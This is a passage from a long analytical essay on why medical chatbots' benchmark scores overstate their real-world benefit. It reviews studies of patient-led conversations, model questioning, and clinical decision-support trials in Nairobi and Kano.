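and the difference between the model's accuracy and theirs is $(1-f)(p-u)$. With $p$ at 90%, $u$ at 60% and half the users following the advice, users are right 75% of the time. If a more convincing model gets nine in ten to follow it, they are right 87% of the time, and the gap has shrunk from 15 points to 3. This is the optimists' argument in a few symbols, and it works.

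A more persuasive model helps users on average but makes them worse off on cases it usually gets wrong. Suppose the same model is right only 40% of the time on a rare kind of case. Users are then right 50% of the time if half of them follow it, but only 42% of the time if nine in ten do. Users could avoid this by telling good advice from bad, but in the Oxford trial they kept correct suggestions only slightly more often than suggestions in general. According to the Computer History Museum's *A Giant Leap* (2026), Wachter told an audience that modern AI often feels like a person in conversation, and that this makes it harder to know when to trust it.

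### Accuracy on the line

The most technical argument for relying on scores comes from older work on image recognition. Machine-learning researchers call data like a model's training data *in-distribution* and data from somewhere else *out-of-distribution*. A hospital that buys a model trained on other hospitals' scans needs to know how accurate it is on out-of-distribution data. Theory gave only loose limits on how far accuracy might fall from in-distribution to out-of-distribution data.

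Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, measured it instead. They trained models on one dataset, tested each on held-out images from that dataset and on images from a different source, and plotted the two accuracies against each other. After more than 3,000 models and 100,000 evaluations, they found that on many pairs of datasets the points fell almost exactly on a straight line:

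$$\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{new}}) = m\,\Phi^{-1}(a_{\text{test}}) + c$$

Here $a_{\text{test}}$ is accuracy on the familiar data and $a_{\text{new}}$ is accuracy on the new data. The function $\Phi^{-1}$, the inverse of the bell curve's cumulative distribution, stretches the scale near 0 and 100%, so a rise from 95 to 99% counts as a large step. For satellite photographs from later years, the line accounted for 98.4% of the variation among 162 models. Old methods such as nearest neighbours fell on the same lines as modern neural networks.

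If the line holds, a better test score means better performance in the new setting. This is hard to reconcile with the May paper by Raman and colleagues, who write that improving a model on a benchmark will not improve deployment when the problem is the validity of the evaluation. The gap between the two settings can also shrink. On an illustrative line with $m = 1$ and $c = -0.5$, a model at 95% in testing gets about 87% in the new setting, while a model at 99% gets about 97%. The loss falls from nearly 8 points to between 2 and 3 without anyone having listed an assumption.

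Finding $m$ and $c$ still requires accuracy figures from the new setting, and accuracy in the two settings does not always follow a line. In one of the exceptions that Miller and colleagues report, they trained models to spot breast cancer in images of tissue from several hospitals, then tested them on images from another hospital that stained and scanned its slides differently. Models that scored 95% on images from the familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is chance, to 95% on images from the new one. Neither averaging ten training runs of each model nor starting from models already trained on a large collection of everyday photographs removed the spread. A buyer who saw only the scores from the familiar hospitals could not have told which models would work at the new one.

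Later work suggests that the exceptions may be less rare than they seemed. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu et al., 2025) shows that noisy data combined with irrelevant features can reverse the relationship, so that models with higher test accuracy do worse on new data. *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* (Salaudeen, Chiou et al., 2025) argues that the line partly reflects how researchers chose their datasets. A model may fail in a new setting because it has learned a shortcut, such as relying on a mark that one hospital prints on the X-rays of patients with a certain disease. A test reveals the shortcut only if it stops working in the new data. Salaudeen and colleagues worked out when this happens and found that most leading datasets still show accuracy on the line, which suggests that they don't test for harmful shortcuts.

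An average can also hide failures when accuracy on test data and accuracy on new data seem perfectly correlated. For *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Olawale Salaudeen and colleagues at MIT trained thousands of models and searched the new data for examples that the models with the highest test accuracy tended to get wrong. In some datasets, these examples made up more than half of the new data. Marzyeh Ghassemi, a co-author, says in MIT EECS's *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics* that the best model on average could be the worst for between 6 and 75% of the new data. Chest X-ray models with better overall accuracy did worse on patients with an enlarged central chest cavity. The search was designed to find failures, so 75% is the worst case, but a hospital would want to know about even the 6%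 if those were its emergency cases.

Most of this evidence concerns image classifiers that are small by current standards. Salaudeen told Stanford HAI that researchers in the field tend to assume that training on very large datasets guarantees accurate performance in deployment. A supporter of today's much larger models could argue that this assumption is becoming true. *Aggregate Accuracy Hides Diagnosis-Specific Failure in Medical Vision-Language Models* (2026) provides some evidence against that. It reports that the performance of models that handle both images and text, some general-purpose and some adapted to medicine, dropped drastically on particular chest X-ray findings. The main result held up on a second dataset, in which a radiologist had outlined every collapsed lung.

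A further problem for chatbots is that Miller and colleagues changed only the images, and no user came between the classifier and the result. At best, a health service can learn about task assumptions from the line. In the Oxford trial, Command R+ was the worst of the three models at naming a relevant condition from the full vignette but the best at naming one in conversation with a user. Three models are far too few to establish a trend in either direction, but these results don't suggest a line.

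A more promising idea is to repair the benchmark. *Aligning Language Model Benchmarks with Pairwise Preferences* (2026) starts from the premise that benchmark scores predict real usefulness poorly, then gives more weight to the questions that best reproduce a ranking of models by preference. Across 4,576 models and six benchmarks, the reweighted scores ranked new models surprisingly well. This supports the view that ordinary benchmarks can become good enough. However, the method needs a preference ranking to start with, and in these experiments the ranking came from reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers in place of a person. To use the method for headache advice, a health service would first have to find out which chatbots help patients most.

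### Why coding was easier

Benchmarks have worked well for programming because evaluators can run code in an isolated environment, or sandbox, much as it will run in use. As Raman and colleagues reply, no sandbox includes the patient. The ease of checking code has also shaped how models improve. In reinforcement learning, a developer rewards a model for successful attempts, which is difficult unless a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on verifiable tasks and on open-ended ones. In their own tests, expert reviewers rejected the research papers that AI agents wrote.

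METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI, is known for a graph of the length of tasks the best models can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. In the original version, that length doubled every four months. Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Models Lag on Judgment-Heavy Tasks* (2026) describes a similar finding in an update to the graph, where some abilities kept improving exponentially but performance on tasks requiring judgement lagged. In one of those tasks, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its researchers judged none of the results useful. This counts against the hope that capable models will soon take over evaluation themselves.

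Medicine includes both verifiable and open-ended tasks. A diagnosis based on a vignette can be checked against an answer key, but it is much harder to verify how well a model gets a frightened person to describe a headache properly, or judges how far to push him. If Kapoor and colleagues are right, medical benchmark scores will rise faster than skill with patients, and the evaluation–deployment gap could widen while both improve. But they describe current models, and the open-ended skills may catch up.

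Even in technical work, a benchmark score can be a poor guide to how a model performs in use. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares two sets of figures for the length of task that models can complete 80% of the time, one extrapolated from benchmarks and the other from inside OpenAI and Google. The benchmark estimates were 33 times OpenAI's figure and 41 times Google's. The two sets may not measure the same thing, but the difference in what they measure would have to be large to explain gaps of this size.

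In *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative*, Perrett, Elliott and colleagues (2026) tested how severe a model's errors can be. They gave OpenAI's Codex 5.2, a coding model that the company has since replaced, the instructions from a 2016 statistics competition. Entrants had to write one program that would estimate the effect of a treatment in 7,700 datasets they could not see. The model wrote 20 programs. Three did not run, eight did about as well as the middling human teams, and five made extreme errors, two of them by more than 100 billion standard deviations. Those two are fairly harmless because nobody would believe such a number. A program that was off by about three standard deviations is more worrying. Although 0.8 already counts as a large effect, a hurried reader might have accepted its answer. A newer model would presumably fail less often, but someone would still have to check its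 remaining failures one by one to know whether they were absurd or plausible.

### The cost of waiting

Wachter's argument has the most moral force, because testing takes time and people fall ill in the meantime. "A.I. doesn't have to be perfect to be better," he writes in the New York Times essay. He told Tradeoffs, in *We Can't Afford All These Humans* (2026), that Americans without good insurance often can't see a primary care doctor or a cardiologist and end up in the emergency room. They may have no alternative to a chatbot, and he told Riddle that a chatbot's advice is "substantially better than nothing" and better than advice from a second cousin.

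This is a good reason to reject perfection as the standard, but the comparison that replaces it requires measurements. If a chatbot would prevent ten deaths a month, a six-month trial before release means up to sixty more deaths. If it would cause ten deaths a month, the same trial prevents up to sixty. The urgency is equal in both cases, and a health service can learn which case it is in only from evidence about outcomes. Wachter often compares medical AI with self-driving cars, whose mistakes attract intense scrutiny even though they may be safer overall than human drivers. Kapoor and colleagues also cite resistance to these cars as an example of people blocking useful technology. But the case for the cars rests on their safety record, which had to be compiled from driving on real roads.

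The comparison also depends on who the patient is. The Oxford trial's control group could use the NHS and its website, so its results are weak evidence about an uninsured American with no doctor, for whom Wachter's optimism may be justified. His argument also rests on an assumption about what alternatives people have, and it is strongest when that assumption is explicit.

Evaluating a chatbot need not keep anyone from using it. OpenAI told NPR that more than 40 million people a day already ask ChatGPT about health. If a health service spends six months testing a chatbot, it delays its own endorsement, but the public can keep using the product. Delay does much more harm when patients can't get the tool without permission, as with a chatbot that prescribes.

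A hospital could also adopt the tool now and fix problems as they appear. The Atlantic's *A Better Way to Think About AI* (2025) rejects this approach, arguing that "imperfect automation is not a first step toward perfect automation", just as jumping halfway across a canyon is not a first step toward crossing it. That claim is too broad, since Claude Code improved in much this way, but it applies better where the first failures are deaths.

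Wachter is cautious about speed for a different reason. He told Tradeoffs that electronic health records disappointed doctors partly because hospitals expected immediate results when they needed to reorganise the work, which often takes a decade or two. He is glad that hospitals began with AI scribes, which turn a recorded appointment into the doctor's notes. If a hospital starts with high-stakes uses and has a disaster before it has built up any trust, people will say the technology isn't ready, and patients who could have benefited will wait longer.

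## Whether newer models cope better with real patients' questions

Anyone who hopes a newer model will ask the student how fast his headache came on is predicting that newer models will lose fewer points to patients' wording and to conversation, which are the task terms of the gap.

Hager and colleagues (2024) found that language models with strong exam scores were weaker at diagnosing patients from hospital records. Results from later models have greatly reduced that concern. In *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care*, Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues (2026) describe a blinded study in which OpenAI's o1 outperformed attending physicians at every stage of real emergency cases. But clinicians had written the records, and even the brief notes from first triage contained what a professional had judged important. Patients who type their own questions have to decide for themselves which details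 to include.

### Scores over successive models

HealthBench, OpenAI's health benchmark, consists of realistic conversations, and a model earns points by meeting criteria that doctors wrote. According to OpenAI, GPT-4o, one of the three models in the Oxford trial, scored 32.0%, o1 scored 41.8% and o3 scored 59.8%. On a harder subset, they scored 0%, 7.9% and 31.6%. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 are now old. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026) still has a section on HealthBench, but recent scores are hard to compare with the early ones because some are adjusted for answer length. LLM Reference, a site that tracks benchmarks, lists an adjusted score of 33.1 on the hard subset for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is close to o3's score, but because of the adjustment it does not show that progress stopped at o3.

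Models have also become better at following long conversations. On *MedMT-Bench* (2026), which tests whether models remember and understand long medical exchanges, human graders gave GPT-4o 31.5%, GPT-4.1 38.75% and GPT-5 59.75%. The gain is large, but GPT-5 still failed about two times in five.

The way evaluators run a benchmark can hide this ability. *MDIA* (2026) examines HealthBench Professional, a version of HealthBench with 525 tasks, of which only 115 include earlier turns of a conversation. By default, a common scoring program gives the model only the last message. Restoring the earlier turns raised GPT-5's score from 52.2% to 58.5%. The whole gain came from those 115 tasks, where it amounts to about 29 points. GPT-5 evidently makes good use of what a patient said earlier, but nearly four-fifths of the benchmark's tasks don't test this.

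OpenAI also reports progress on a different skill, asking for missing facts. For its *Improving health intelligence in ChatGPT* (2026), doctors wrote replies to representative health conversations, with unlimited time and internet access but no AI. Other doctors compared these with models' replies, reviewing 3,500 responses in all. They found that GPT-5.5 Instant, the model then available to free users, less often failed to ask for needed context than either older models or the doctors who wrote replies. It also missed fewer red flags, the symptoms that point to something dangerous.

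However, a doctor writing a single reply isn't taking a history, so this is weak evidence of how the model compares with a consultation. When a benchmark scores a single reply, nobody answers the model's questions, so the model can earn credit for asking about the headache even if the student wouldn't have understood the question. *Towards Better Health Conversations* (2025), a study of laypeople with real health questions, warns that automated tests may overestimate how much models help because they assume users know which facts to share.

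### Letting the model lead

*SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026) tested five chatbots with people who had symptoms of their own. The researchers, most of whom work at Google, recruited participants through the company's Fitbit app between June 2025 and April 2026. In total, 13,917 people completed a conversation with one of the chatbots, assigned at random. All five ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which Google has since replaced several times, and only their instructions differed.

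One chatbot had to keep to health topics and list possible diagnoses, but otherwise let the user direct the conversation. Breda and colleagues think all the major consumer chatbots work this way. Two others asked the standard questions that medical students learn, such as where the pain is, when it began and what makes it worse. The last two chose their own questions.

Participants could report a healthcare provider's diagnosis, either straight away or two weeks later. A chatbot counted as right if its top five suggestions included that diagnosis. The chatbots with standard questions were right in 77.5% of cases and those that chose their own in 72.1%, not a significant difference. All four did better than the user-led chatbot, by an average of 27.57%. The paper is unclear about whether this difference is relative or in percentage points. The user-led chatbot was right about 59% of the time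 if it is relative, or about 47% if it is in percentage points.

The effect is large either way, and it did not require a better model. The interviewing chatbots drew out facts that users would otherwise have omitted, as the optimists had predicted conversation would.

The result probably overstates how well the chatbots handle very vague users. Only 1,228 participants reported a usable diagnosis. For the doctors' review, Breda and colleagues kept conversations in which the user had typed at least ten words, and used Gemini to discard any that gave too little information to support a medical assessment. This filter makes sense for judging diagnoses, but it removes conversations that ended with too little information, which is one of the failures at issue.

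The doctors who reviewed 517 of the conversations produced less accurate lists of diagnoses than the chatbots. But they worked from finished transcripts and could not ask questions themselves. Breda and Sunshine (2026) acknowledge in Google's summary of *SymptomAI* that clinicians might have drawn out different information if they had led the interview.

Comparing these percentages with the Oxford trial's results also does not measure progress, because the illnesses and scoring rules differed. The percentages describe what the chatbot suggested, so the closest Oxford figure is the 66 to 73% of conversations in which a model named a relevant condition, not the users' much lower score.

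### A hundred patients in Boston

In 2025, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues tested a more recent model, Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer), on patients with urgent care appointments at a large primary care practice in Boston. They reported the results in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026). Each patient chatted with AMIE by text up to five days before the visit, and the clinician received the transcript and a summary.

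AMIE ran on Gemini 2.5 with no additional medical training. Its developers instead gave it a procedure in which it kept a running list of possible diagnoses and missing information, asked questions to fill the gaps, and summarised the patient's story so the patient could correct it before AMIE offered any assessment.

One hundred patients finished the chat, and 98 of them attended the appointment. Eight weeks later, doctors worked out each patient's final diagnosis from the medical records. AMIE had listed it, or something very close, in 90% of cases. It was among the first three suggestions in 75% and at the top in 56%. Reviewers who did not know the source rated AMIE's lists of diagnoses about as highly as the clinicians' lists, but found the clinicians' plans more practical and cost-effective. The comparison was unequal because the clinicians could examine the patient, and many had read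 AMIE's transcript first.

A doctor watched every chat live and could stop it if harm seemed possible, but none was stopped. With no stops in 100 conversations, the true rate could still be about 3%, and these conversations were fairly safe to begin with. Clinic staff had already decided that none of the patients needed emergency care. Patients also had to have a single complaint, speak mainly English and use a computer instead of a phone, and the study excluded pregnancy and mental health problems. The student with the haemorrhage would not have been eligible. Sivanathan and colleagues call the design responsible but the exact opposite of autonomous triage, because it removed the cases that triage exists to catch.

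In two chats, the patient wanted to discuss something other than the reason recorded for the visit, which a vignette would never reveal. In another case, the supervising doctor stepped in to clarify symptoms and check for a possible emergency, which the patient did not have.

Sivanathan and colleagues find similar selection in a study of an autonomous primary care service, whose leading diagnosis matched the clinician's in 96.3% of 1,094 encounters. That figure covers only cases in which the system's confidence passed a threshold. Agreement was 87.0% in the cases below it. A threshold is a good safety measure if a clinician takes over the remaining cases, but a health service without this safeguard should not expect 96.3% agreement.

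Nobody appears to have published a repeat of the Oxford trial with current models. The closest study is a nationwide randomised study of AI in virtual care, which Google Research announced with Included Health, a US provider, in *Collaborating on a nationwide randomized study of AI in real-world virtual care*. Google Research's *Advancing AMIE towards expert-level audio-visual clinical consultations* describes the study as ongoing.

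Even a repeat would cover only part of how people use these systems. *More than Decision Support* (Cao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) followed 25 patients for four weeks through diaries and interviews. The patients returned to chatbots throughout an illness to understand medical jargon, prepare for talking to doctors, weigh decisions and find company. An evaluation of one conversation about one symptom misses problems that arise between conversations.

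### When the patient leaves out the important fact

Sivanathan and colleagues argue that better models alone won't fix the main problem. In their example, a woman of 41 tells a chatbot that she has had a headache since yesterday. She doesn't mention that it peaked within seconds, and the chatbot doesn't ask. When prompted, it names a subarachnoid haemorrhage as one possibility, then recommends routine follow-up. The paper calls the missing skill "reasoning from silence", or recognising that a patient may have left out a symptom only because nobody asked about it.

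The example is invented, but Sivanathan and colleagues also cite a 2026 test by Auger and Scott with 1,000 simulated headache consultations. Given complete histories, models of this kind diagnosed 97.5% of cases correctly. As the histories shrank to a fifth of the information, the models became slightly more cautious, but not nearly enough. The rate at which they recognised that they could not yet decide rose only from 5.2 to 13.8%, and their lists of possible diagnoses did not get longer. Patients can also get facts wrong. In another test that Sivanathan and colleagues cite, adding a plausible falsehood to medical questions cut average accuracy from 71.1 to 38.0%.

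Their explanation is that models learn to continue text in the most probable way and then to please users. Neither goal reflects how much worse it is to miss a haemorrhage than to order an unnecessary scan. This seems right about how models are trained by default, but it seems to overstate the limits on better models. OpenAI's doctors already write criteria about missed red flags and missing context, and a developer could penalise missed emergencies more heavily in training.

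Sivanathan and colleagues have better support for their claim that asking more questions does not automatically help. In a 2024 test with simulated patients, prompting models to gather more history lowered diagnostic accuracy by up to 11.3%, while the interviews in the SymptomAI study raised it. The studies used different models, patients and instructions, so it's hard to say which of these caused the opposite results.

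Good questioning is also mathematically difficult because some facts are alarming only in combination. A system that always picks the single question most likely to improve its decision may never ask about such facts, since learning any one of them alone would not change its advice. It has to plan a sequence of questions, as doctors do when they work through a standard history without expecting any single answer to matter.

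### Advice before questions

*LLMs for Medical Consultation Are Evaluated Too Late*, published in August 2026 by Yining Hua and colleagues, examines the first minutes of a consultation. It opens with an example from ChatGPT running GPT-5.5 Instant, whose questions OpenAI's doctors had rated highly. A user wrote that they were throwing up and maybe had food poisoning. The reply advised small sips of water and bland food, listed warning signs, and only then asked about age, major medical conditions and other symptoms. A grader checking whether the model had sought context would have had to say yes, even though a sick person who stopped reading after the food advice would never have seen the questions.

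To study this more systematically, Hua and colleagues wrote four cases that start with a short, misspelled and mostly harmless-sounding message and reveal the danger later:

- A man of 60 has a stomach ache and nausea, and plans to drink and go to sleep. He could be having a heart attack.
- A 25-year-old's chest hurts, with a stabbing pain on breathing in.
- A person who thinks they have food poisoning turns out to have diabetes and to have skipped their insulin, which can lead to ketoacidosis, a life-threatening build-up of acid in the blood.
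- A person with a sore leg has a swollen calf after a long ride and takes hormonal contraception, which suggests a blood clot. They plan to massage it and go to work.

On 28 July 2026 the researchers sent these messages to three models chosen to approximate the consumer versions of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The models were OpenAI's "chat-latest" (a label the company can move to a new model at any time), Gemini 3.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.6. The researchers ran each model on each case twice, once without instructions and once with a short set. The instructions told the model to ask the few questions most likely to change the urgency before giving advice, to challenge risky plans, to direct the person to the right level of care, and to provide a summary the person could read to a clinician. The instructions did not mention any of the four illnesses.

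| What happened | No instructions | Short instructions |
|---|---|---|
| First reply gave self-care advice before the patient had answered anything | 9 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| First reply asked at least three questions relevant to urgency | 8 of 12 | 12 of 12 |
| Model corrected a dangerous plan once the patient stated it | 8 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Conversation included a summary for a clinician | 0 of 12 | 10 of 12 |
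| First reply to the vomiting patient asked about chronic illness or medication | 0 of 3 | 1 of 3 |

The first two rows overlap because several replies without instructions both gave advice and asked good questions. The instructions mainly changed which came first. They made the least difference to the case that began with chest pain, where all three models started with emergency warnings even without them. Models seem to be careful when a message sounds alarming but less so when it doesn't.

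Only the plan of the man with the stomach ache went uncorrected. Without the instructions, OpenAI's model took "drink" to mean water and told him that small sips were a good idea. With them, it advised him against drinking alcohol and going to sleep. One model without instructions also erred toward alarm. Once the same man had given his age, it warned him of a heart attack in emergency terms, before he had said where the pain was or how bad it was.

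A fixed script does not fully test whether a model asks the right questions, because the patient reveals the diabetes at a set point whether or not the model asks. Hua and colleagues therefore repeated the vomiting and leg cases with Gemini 3.5 Flash playing the patient and giving medical facts only when asked. The long ride came up in all six leg conversations. The diabetes came up in one of the three vomiting conversations without instructions and none of the three with instructions before the simulated patient mentioned skipping insulin as part of a risky plan. Every model then recognised the danger.

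The study is very small. Each column's twelve results come from only four cases, with one run each, and a second run could have gone differently. The difference between one success in three and none in three is too small to show whether the instructions helped or hurt. The team wrote the cases, the instructions and the scoring rules, and judged the transcripts without blinding. They had no doctors for comparison. They also included no harmless cases, so the study cannot show how many people with ordinary food poisoning the instructions would have sent for urgent care. The summaries mostly show that models will write them when told to. Hua and colleagues acknowledge these limits, and add that the models' final advice was usually cautious with or without the instructions.

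### Prompting or testing

The study can be read as support for the optimists. The models could already ask questions before advising, and a paragraph of instructions was enough to make them do it. The larger studies fit this reading, since Breda and colleagues changed only the instructions and AMIE had no extra medical training. A developer could add such a paragraph in an afternoon, and a future model might ask questions first without being told to. On this reading, the failure came from the product's settings, and it would be odd to build an evaluation framework around something so easy to fix.

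The other reading is that an ordinary score could not have revealed the failure. The final advice was mostly sound, so these models would have passed a benchmark that graded it. Hua and colleagues noticed the order of questions and advice only because they doubted that patients arrive with a well-formed problem and read to the end.

Both readings fit the instruction to ask questions first. An experienced triage nurse could perhaps have written it without any study, since asking first is routine for nurses. The first reading has more trouble explaining the missed diabetes. In the fixed-script transcripts, the instructed model asked sensible questions, corrected the patient's plan and wrote a neat summary, so a reader might well have considered the problem solved. Only testing with a patient who volunteered nothing showed that the models could follow the instructions and still miss the decisive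 fact. The fix therefore needed its own test, and it will need another whenever the model changes, because an instruction that works on one version may not work on the next.

But this argument supports testing the right thing more than using any particular form. The BenchmarkCard's item on complete information would have drawn attention to missing facts, but not to models giving advice before asking questions.

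### How much of the gap is left

Raman and colleagues attributed 31 points of the Oxford gap to the task terms, and nobody yet knows how many of those points a current model would lose. Measuring that requires giving the same model the same cases twice, once in a doctor's complete description and once through the patient. The Fitbit and Boston studies tested models only through patients, so even AMIE's 90% shows good performance with patients but not how much better AMIE would have done with a doctor's description.

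The evidence suggests that newer models' performance drops much less when the facts are somewhere in the conversation, even if they are late, misspelled or scattered. Progress is less certain with facts that the patient never mentions, and any progress depends heavily on whether the developer has told the model to interview people. A model from 2026 will very probably tell the student to go to hospital if he types that the pain hit him all at once. If he mentions only a bad headache and a loud film, his safety depends on whether the chatbot asks how the pain began, which current chatbots may do first, last or not at all.

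## Whether more accurate advice leads to better decisions and health

Even if the chatbot asks how the pain began and gives the right advice, the student still has to follow it, and following it has to benefit his health. Raman and colleagues' outcome assumptions cover these two steps, so anyone who expects more capable models to close the whole gap must also expect the losses at these steps to shrink.

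Most of the evidence comes from studies in which a model advised health workers instead of patients. Accurate advice should be more likely to improve decisions in that setting, because a health worker can examine the patient and ought to be better than the patient at telling good advice from bad.

### Traffic lights in Nairobi

Penda Health runs clinics in Nairobi, Kenya, where patients mostly see a clinical officer, a health worker with three years of academic training and a year's internship. Penda's record system includes a tool called AI Consult. Whenever the officer finishes typing in an important field, such as the diagnosis, a language model checks the notes in the background and returns a green, yellow or red light. The officer can ignore a yellow light but has to read and acknowledge a red one before continuing, and still makes all the decisions.

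An earlier version worked only if the officer clicked a button. Officers used it in about 60% of visits and often disregarded correct advice, so Penda rebuilt it to run automatically. Penda chose GPT-4o for the new version partly because it was fast. A model that reasoned for longer might have given better advice but delivered it after the officer had told the patient what would happen next.

*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared care by clinicians with and without an AI decision-support tool across 39,849 patient visits. Most of the team came from Penda and OpenAI, but independent physicians rated the visits. Clinicians with the tool made 32% fewer errors in taking the patient's history, 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, or about one treatment error avoided for every 14 visits. In follow-up calls, 3.8% of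 the tool group's patients said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the others, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The ratings are weakened by the fact that physicians judged the care from the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes. An officer who always asked about allergies but never recorded the answers would seem to improve without doing anything new for the patient. GPT-4.1's ratings of the visits showed a larger benefit than the physicians' ratings did, with 22% fewer treatment errors.

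A randomised trial at Penda's clinics then measured patient outcomes, and Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues reported the results in June 2026 in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*. They randomly assigned 103 clinical officers in 16 clinics to work with or without AI Consult, and enrolled 9,691 patients between April and July 2025. Research assistants who did not know which officers had the tool phoned the patients 3 and 14 days after the visit. The main outcome was treatment failure, meaning that the patient came back with unresolved symptoms, unexpectedly needed emergency or higher-level care, or suffered a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death.

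Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) whose officer had the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) whose officer did not. These raw rates don't account for how unevenly the two groups were spread across clinics. At one clinic, 329 patients saw an officer with the tool and only 24 saw an officer without it. After adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 0.77 times as high with the tool (95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08). In absolute terms, the effect of the tool could range from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients to one more.

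The trial was too small to detect a modest benefit reliably. Agweyu and colleagues planned it to detect a halving of treatment failure, from 2% to 1%, but their best estimate was a smaller reduction of about five failures per 1,000 patients. Bilal Mateen, the senior author, says in Michigan Public's *This AI tool promises a 'second pair of eyes' to clinicians* (2026) that detecting a meaningful difference would take about 139,000 people. The trial doesn't settle whether the modest benefit exists, but such a benefit could be worth having. Penda records more than 1,000 visits a day, so five fewer failures per 1,000 would mean about five fewer a day, and the model costs 4 cents per patient.

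Sumant Ranji, a physician at the University of California, San Francisco, summarises the trial differently in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*: "The process improved, but the outcome did not." The process did improve, since six family physicians on an expert panel were more likely to approve of the diagnosis and the treatment plan when the officer had the tool, with odds about 1.7 times as high for each. But the claim about the outcome is too strong, because a confidence interval that includes a sizeable benefit doesn't rule one out. Ranji is also right that, more broadly, hospitals have spent decades improving things that are easy to measure and have often found that patients did no better. A health service that saw only the panel's ratings would have expected a clearer gain in health than the trial could find.

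### Why better plans may not show up in health

In the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial*, Alastair Denniston, a co-author, gives one explanation for the gap. Many patients in primary care have conditions that get better without much treatment, so even a real improvement in a clinician's reasoning may change little. A more capable model can't close this part of the gap, because better advice makes no difference to a cold that would clear up in a week anyway.

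Officers also did not always follow the tool's advice. The expert panel reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 91.8% of them. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3%, and not at all in 23.2%. The panel thought the officer's decision about whether to follow it was unjustified in 71.6% of cases.

A more capable model could therefore have made these alerts only slightly safer or more appropriate. It could still have helped by flagging problems that GPT-4o missed, or by giving better explanations. Vyonne Njeri, a clinical officer at Penda, told NPR that she finds the recommendations helpful about half the time.

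Njeri also described a case where the tool may have mattered a great deal. She thought a four-month-old boy had a cold, but a yellow alert prompted her to check his heart because his heart rate was high. She heard a whoosh through the stethoscope, and a specialist later confirmed a congenital heart defect. The trial might have missed a benefit like this, since a baby with an undiagnosed heart defect can look much the same after two weeks as one whose defect has been found. Agweyu and colleagues acknowledge that 14 days may have been too short. Treatment failure within two weeks is still a proxy for health, though a closer one than a rating of the notes.

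### The same patients, seen twice

*Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (Abaluck, Pless and colleagues, 2026) used 660 visits at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria, to test whether a plan that looks better on paper also looks better to someone who has met the patient. A community health worker saw the patient, wrote a plan, read a language model's comments on it and wrote a revised plan. A physician then examined the same patient independently and provided the actual treatment. That evening or the next day, the physician rated both of the health worker's plans, which the researchers had labelled only A and B.

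After seeing the model's advice, the health workers changed their prescriptions for 54% of patients, and in 95% of visits they reported that the model had helped them provide better care. Physicians who had met the patients found errors in 64% of the original plans. The share was less than one percentage point lower for the revised plans, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The rate of missing medications fell by 2.5 percentage points from 38%, but the health workers also ordered more tests that the physicians considered useless.

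Academic physicians then reviewed 59 of the cases from the written record. They found errors in 63% of the original plans and about 16 percentage points fewer in the revised ones. The physicians who had met the patients rated the same plans and found a drop of less than four points, which was not significant. Abaluck and colleagues had picked cases in which the on-site physician expected serious harm from the original plan or saw a large difference between the two plans, so these figures do not describe typical patients.

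The disagreement seems to come mostly from patients with uncontrolled high blood pressure. After reading the model's comments, health workers more often acted on it, and the academic reviewers expected this to prevent more harm than the on-site physicians expected. The academics had more training and may have been right about the long-term risk. Or the on-site physicians may have known that a patient had come about something else and would not keep up a more aggressive treatment. The study doesn't show which explanation is correct.

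Laboratory tests are a better check because they don't depend on anyone's opinion of the plan. The researchers offered patients with relevant symptoms tests for malaria, urinary tract infection and anaemia, even when the physician had not ordered them. After the model's comments, health workers dropped 31 malaria tests, of which 30 were negative and one was positive. In the positive case, the health worker misunderstood a comment to make sure the test was positive before treating, and removed the test but kept the drug. Health workers also added 27 anaemia tests, of which one was positive. This was about 4%, compared with 11% among all the patients in the anaemia screening, so choosing patients at random would have worked better. Treatment for the three conditions did not become significantly more accurate.

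Health workers barely distinguished good advice from bad. The model suggested an average of 3.8 changes per patient. Of these, 53% would have brought the health worker's plan closer to the physician's, 35% would have moved it further away, and the effect of the rest was unclear. The paper's counts imply that health workers followed about 37% of the suggestions that would have brought their plans closer and 34% of those that would have moved them further away. The physician's plan is an imperfect standard, since physicians failed to order tests for most of the anaemia that screening found. Another limitation is that GPT-5 sorted the suggestions. But unless the sorting was very poor, the health workers were little better at picking out good advice than the untrained participants in the Oxford trial.

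The advice may have been poor because the model saw only what the health worker had written down. To test this, Abaluck and colleagues replaced the health worker's notes on symptoms and examination with the physician's, kept the health worker's plan, and asked the model to comment again. Advice about laboratory tests improved. Suggestions that matched the physician's choices rose from about 0.37 to 0.47 per patient, and suggestions that went against them fell from 0.49 to 0.42. Advice about prescriptions did not change significantly. The model still made more than one suggestion per patient that would have moved the plan away from the physician's.

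This result is weak evidence that better questioning will not solve the whole problem. A physician had already done the questioning, and most of the difference remained. However, the physician's notes may have been incomplete, and a newer model might make better use of them.

### When a citation looks right

If models gave bad advice less often, it would matter less that health workers can't recognise it. But people may check a better model's advice less carefully, especially if the model appears to show its evidence.

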